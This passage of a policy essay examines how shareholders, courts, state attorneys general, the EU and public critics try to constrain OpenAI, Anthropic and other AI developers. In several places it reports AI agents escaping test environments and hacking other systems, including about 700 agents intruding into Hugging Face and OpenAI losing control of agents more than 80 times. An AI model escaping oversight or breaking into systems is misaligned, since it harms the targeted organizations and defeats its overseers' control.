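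The exchange of figures between OpenAI and Anthropic is a small example of how cooperation could begin. OpenAI published first, and Anthropic answered within two weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the numbers gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. But neither company gave up much, and each could see at once whether the other had published, whereas a secret training run would be far harder to detect and far more profitable.

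The two companies could not settle the matter on their own. If Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer stayed outside the agreement and came close to catching up, both members would again have reason to release. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break antitrust law. OpenAI has said it will build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support," but the developers may need a government's permission to agree on a delay and its help to detect cheating.

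## What shareholders, courts, officials and the public can do

Even if an AI developer does not restrain itself, shareholders can vote and sue, officials can investigate and fine it, and anyone can criticize it publicly. Since 2024 all of these groups have tried to change how the leading AI companies behave, but only a few of their attempts have clearly succeeded.

### Ballots at Meta and Alphabet

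A shareholder of a listed American company can put a proposal on the ballot for its annual meeting. The federal rule has long allowed this with as little as $2,000 of stock, held for three years. Most proposals ask for a report or a new policy, and the board can ignore them even if they pass. The board of an ordinary company has reason to take them seriously, because the same shareholders vote on the directors.

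Boardroom Alpha, which tracks corporate votes, counted eight proposals about AI on the 2026 ballots of Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. The proposals at Alphabet and Meta had almost no chance of passing, because founders hold most of the votes. The totals still give some idea of what other shareholders want. If founders cast a fraction f of all votes, all against a proposal, and the proposal receives a fraction s of all votes, its support among other shareholders' votes is s/(1 − f).

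Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of Meta's votes. A proposal on oversight of the data Meta uses for AI got 10.2 percent, according to *Meta AGM Results*, so about 26 percent of the other votes favored it. The real figure was probably higher because some of the other shareholders don't vote, which raises Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast.

| Proposal | Share of all votes | Estimated share without the founders |
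|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026: oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 26% or more |
| Meta, 2026: one vote per share | 26.5% | 68% or more |
| Alphabet, before 2026: report on data used for AI | 12.4% | 26–38% |
| Alphabet, 2025: outside review of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% | 30–44% |
| Alphabet, 2026: one vote per share | 31% | 65–96% |

The totals for Alphabet's two AI proposals come from PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* and another page in the investor network's database. The lower estimates assume that everyone voted and exclude only the 52 percent of votes held by Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The higher estimates use the method in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis that excludes every ten-vote share and counts only votes cast. Its ratio comes from the 2026 meeting, so it fits earlier meetings only if turnout was similar.

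A large minority of outside investors therefore seems to want more information about AI, but founder control is not the only reason AI proposals fail. Neither Microsoft nor IBM has a controlling founder. A proposal about the sources of Microsoft's AI data got a little over a third of the vote in December 2024, and IBM's AI proposal got 2.4 percent. These proposals concerned data and advertising, so an investor who opposed them might still vote to delay a dangerous model, as Hart and Zingales's theory predicts for people who own a little of every company.

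Companies can also keep proposals off the ballot. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* reports that Amazon tried to exclude seven in 2026 and that none reached a vote.

Investors might have more influence before they buy, while a company still wants their money, but one cautious buyer has little leverage when others are eager to buy. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its share sale until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Anthropic went ahead, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* described the price as higher than anticipated.

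### When a false safety claim is securities fraud

Under American securities law, shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue to recover money from a listed company that misled them about a material fact. They normally have to show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. They do not each have to prove that they read the statement, because courts presume that a false claim affects the market price everyone pays.

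The rule for a prospectus is stricter because buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's prospectus had falsely described a safeguard, and that the shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $70 when the truth emerged. Buyers could claim up to $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion on the 980 million shares in the initial sale. This is more than 12,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's AI safety law. But the rule measures losses from the offering price, so if the shares had first risen to $97 and then fallen to $90, buyers would have to use the ordinary rule and prove knowledge or recklessness.

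Investors and regulators have used these laws after fatal accidents. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle accusations by the Securities and Exchange Commission that, after a 737 MAX crashed, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. The mining company Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 over statements about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed in Brazil and killed 270 people. Some of those statements were in Vale's sustainability reports, so a company can be liable for what it tells the public as well as for its accounts.

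The money goes to investors, however, not to the people living below the dam. The company pays it, so the cost falls on its current shareholders, including some who were misled. A company that honestly discloses a reckless plan has not defrauded anyone. Courts tend to dismiss phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as salesmanship, which gives lawyers another reason to keep safety promises vague. OpenAI's shares are not listed. Investors who bought them privately can sue for fraud, but would usually have to prove that they relied on the false claim.

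### How two states changed OpenAI's plan

Charity law has had a larger effect on OpenAI than any shareholder. In December 2024 the company announced that a new public benefit corporation would run its business. The nonprofit would receive stock and spend its wealth on health care, education and science, but would no longer control the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed this plan as supervisors of charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired her own lawyers and an investment bank to examine the plan. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

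OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI was still defending its plans and accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions." Negotiations over the details lasted until October.

| | Plan of December 2024 | Plan approved in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's role | Owns stock and runs charitable programs | Also appoints and removes the company's directors |
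| Safety decisions | The ordinary balance of a public benefit corporation | Directors consider only the mission, and the nonprofit's committee can halt a release |
| State oversight | The usual supervision of a charity | Also regular meetings and advance notice of major changes |

Pressure from attorneys general Jennings and Bonta is the most likely cause of the reversal, because they could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, which OpenAI needed to attract investors. Jennings's office also credits the two of them, though it has an obvious interest in doing so, and OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and public criticism at the time.

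The state officials representing humanity's interests also had other priorities, because each depends on one state's voters. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a promise to remain in California among the concessions Bonta won, alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety. Staying is good for the state's jobs and tax revenue, but it does nothing for people in other countries or future generations.

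### Policing the conditions

The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI took more than a year to negotiate, and checking that OpenAI complies could take decades. The agreement gives the Attorney General's office some ways to check. Senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of one of the OpenAI Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its power to choose directors. The state can hire experts to study such a change at the Foundation's expense.

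The bill covers only experts who review those rare transactions. If Bonta's office wants to know whether directors ignored profit when they let a risky test continue, it has to pay for its own specialists or open an investigation. The agreement also sets no fines. It names a court for disputes, but the state would have to prove a breach there, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence about directors' motives.

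OpenAI has kept some of the conditions that are easy to check. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, notes that in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed a second director who does not sit on the company's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The review credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirements of nonprofit control but not their intent.

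The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The safety committee's two requests for delay are now some evidence against his claim, though they came from the one part of the Foundation designed to be separate.

California's most forceful action since the agreement was to sue the Foundation and the company on November 16, 2026. Bonta relied on consumer and public nuisance law rather than the agreement's conditions, so he could have brought the same kind of suit against a developer with no charitable parent.

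### Musk arrives too late

A donor may also try to enforce a charity's purpose. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. According to the Daily Journal, his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

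On May 18, 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours before unanimously deciding that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, The Free Press Journal reported. Musk sued in August 2024, so even the claim with the longer limit was on time only if he could not reasonably have learned of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI had publicly created its for-profit arm in 2019 and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft the same year.

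The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict at once. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Fortune (2026) reported the judge's view that Musk may struggle there because the date the limitations period ended was a factual question and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

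The verdict did not settle the argument about OpenAI's mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors did not need to decide whether Microsoft had assisted a breach. They never reached OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular obstacle when a charity changes gradually. A donor who sues over the first small step may have too little evidence, but waiting for the last may mean missing the deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim over a charitable trust, so the state is better placed than a donor to challenge gradual changes. It is also a more credible guardian than the owner of a competitor, such as Musk. His suit did, however, put several former directors and executives under oath about the events of 2023, which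 no official had done in public.

### Deception and public nuisance

Bonta's November lawsuit treats OpenAI much as the state would treat any business that deceived its customers or endangered its neighbors. It concerns the July intrusion into Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, missed signs that they had escaped, and realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

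The investigation has already revealed information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. Bonta says the company refused to provide details of the rest and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident, and said the company was working constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic's models have also broken into other organizations' systems, so Pusateri is right that the problem extends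 beyond OpenAI. This is a good argument for a rule that covers all developers, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people.

The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one for each misled customer, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. California judges have some discretion in how they count violations. In a case about surgical mesh, they counted Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications and ordered it to pay $302 million. Bonta is also asking for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

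The nuisance claim may matter more than the money. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares, and a judge can order a company to remove it. Bonta does not need to show that OpenAI's agents injured anyone, so the court could act before a disaster. The case might be slow, though. Californian counties sued the makers of lead paint under the same doctrine in 2000 and settled in 2019. AI developers release a new generation of models several times a year, so a safeguard ordered by a judge could be obsolete before the appeals were over.

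Other states have focused on ChatGPT's effect on its users. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, from Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

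### What was left of Character.AI

Injured people and their families can sue too, usually by arguing that a product was defective or lacked a proper warning. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of a little over $32 million, which a court still has to approve. In a bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the case generally come first, and injured people share what remains with the other ordinary creditors. If injured people had claims totaling $200 million, even the entire $32 million would pay them only 16 cents on the dollar.

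Much of Character.AI's value had left the company before most of the lawsuits began. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, more than eighty times the winning bid, to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and investors received a large part of the money. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' cases in January 2026, so those families may not depend on the auction, but later claimants cannot count on a rich partner to help pay.

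Forty-two attorneys general also objected to the sale of users' chats, which were among Character.AI's assets. Bankruptcy can therefore endanger people a company has already harmed in a new way. Character.AI has said it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18 to the buyer.

One remedy is to make companies set money aside before anything goes wrong. Each large American nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all of them must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar rule would have helped Character.AI's users. It would do little in the hypothetical early release, where the harm was $20 trillion, because $16 billion would cover less than a thousandth of that.

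### The European Commission's new powers

A regulator can act before anyone is injured and without proving fraud. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, inspect general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue for a full year at its third-quarter 2026 rate, 3 percent would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

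In the invented example, that would still be only an eighth of what shareholders gained from early release. The power to keep a model out of a market with about 450 million people is probably the stronger threat. Using it would also hurt Europeans, who would lose the model's benefits while people elsewhere kept using it and remained exposed to its risks.

The Commission may soon use these powers. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had already disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

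It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the escapes happened during testing. But it also imposes safety duties on providers of the most capable models, and the Commission has interpreted a model's life as starting with its main training run, long before release. If the companies' lawyers establish that the exemption applies, Europe's regulator will have little power over the stage at which the most worrying incidents have occurred so far.

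### A thousand signatures

People without a vote, a legal claim or an office can still criticize a developer publicly. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." They accuse it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

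*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Oliver Hart, whose work with Zingales explains how market pressure wears down a company's principles. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, signed alongside researchers who fear that it could kill everyone.

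Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic's prospectus supports the claim that it treats AI research by AI as central to its business. Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but it published the new policy with a long explanation, so the signatories are hardly right to say it did so "quietly." On lobbying, the coalition seems to hold two different complaints. The statement objects to "self-serving regulation," which critics could sign whether they think Anthropic wants too much regulation or too little. The Center's announcement accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken safety bills.

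Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives." The company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

The statement had no visible effect on investors. AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17 percent from the offering price. They might have risen further without the statement. But the share price is a poor test of its effect, because an investor who believed that Anthropic would put growth ahead of safety could take that as a reason to buy.

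Employees are a more promising audience, because many joined Anthropic for its mission and the company cannot work without them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. If cautious researchers refuse to work there, Anthropic will find hiring harder. It will also have fewer employees who would object to a dangerous release, or side with the trustees if the founders tried to overrule them.

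Public pressure has worked better when it came with a specific demand that somebody could meet or enforce. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' stock soon after Vox exposed it, because the practice was indefensible and easy to abandon. In 2025, groups with no power over OpenAI petitioned Bonta, who did have it. The November statement asks people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but doesn't specify anything the company should do by a certain date. The coalition that signed it would probably break up if it tried to agree on such a demand.

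### Whether regulators would do better

OpenAI's former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued that self-regulation fails without outside oversight. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware's supreme court, had earlier reached a similar view of companies in general. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), he argued that directors put stockholders first because only stockholders can elect, replace and sue them. He thought that appeals to directors' consciences ignore this and distract people from the harder work of passing laws that protect workers, consumers and the environment.

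Strine's premise that stockholders choose the directors is weaker at OpenAI and Anthropic, where ordinary stockholders do not choose most of them. But his main point still applies, because the people a model might injure did not gain the power investors gave up, and they have no better way than before to enforce a director's good intentions. A law could bind all developers at once, which would also make careful companies much less afraid that careless ones will overtake them.

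A law may disappoint if regulators rely on the companies they oversee, as they did with Boeing's 737 MAX. American aviation officials lacked the staff to check everything in a new aircraft, so they let Boeing employees certify much of it. Boeing did not fully explain to the officials how powerful a new flight-control system had become, and that system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. AI regulators would depend even more on what developers told them, because the technology changes faster and the companies can pay experts far more than a government can.

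Regulators can also be too cautious. Voters blame them when a product they approved kills people, but seldom notice the people who die because a useful product was delayed. After Congress began in 1962 to require proof that new drugs work, the number introduced each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) attributed most of that fall to the law and concluded that it had harmed patients on balance. Other economists pointed out that the decline had begun earlier, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless. But patients would face the same danger if regulators delayed an AI model that could find a treatment.

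Governments also have interests of their own. Officials who want a model for surveillance or war may exempt its developer from rules they enforce on others, and a government worried about a foreign rival may not want any of its developers to slow down. No regulator has authority in every country where a dangerous model could be built.

These are reasons to give regulators tasks that need less judgment. An agency can check whether a company reported an escape within a day much more easily than it can decide whether a model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its models cause even if nobody can prove carelessness. This would leave more of the estimating to the company and its insurers, though only for harms small enough for them to pay for.

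Even a simple reporting rule depends on people inside the company recognizing that there is something to report. OpenAI's staff took months to recognize what its agents were doing. A regulator can punish a developer for failing to look, but it still relies on engineers to notice the warning signs and on managers to listen to them.
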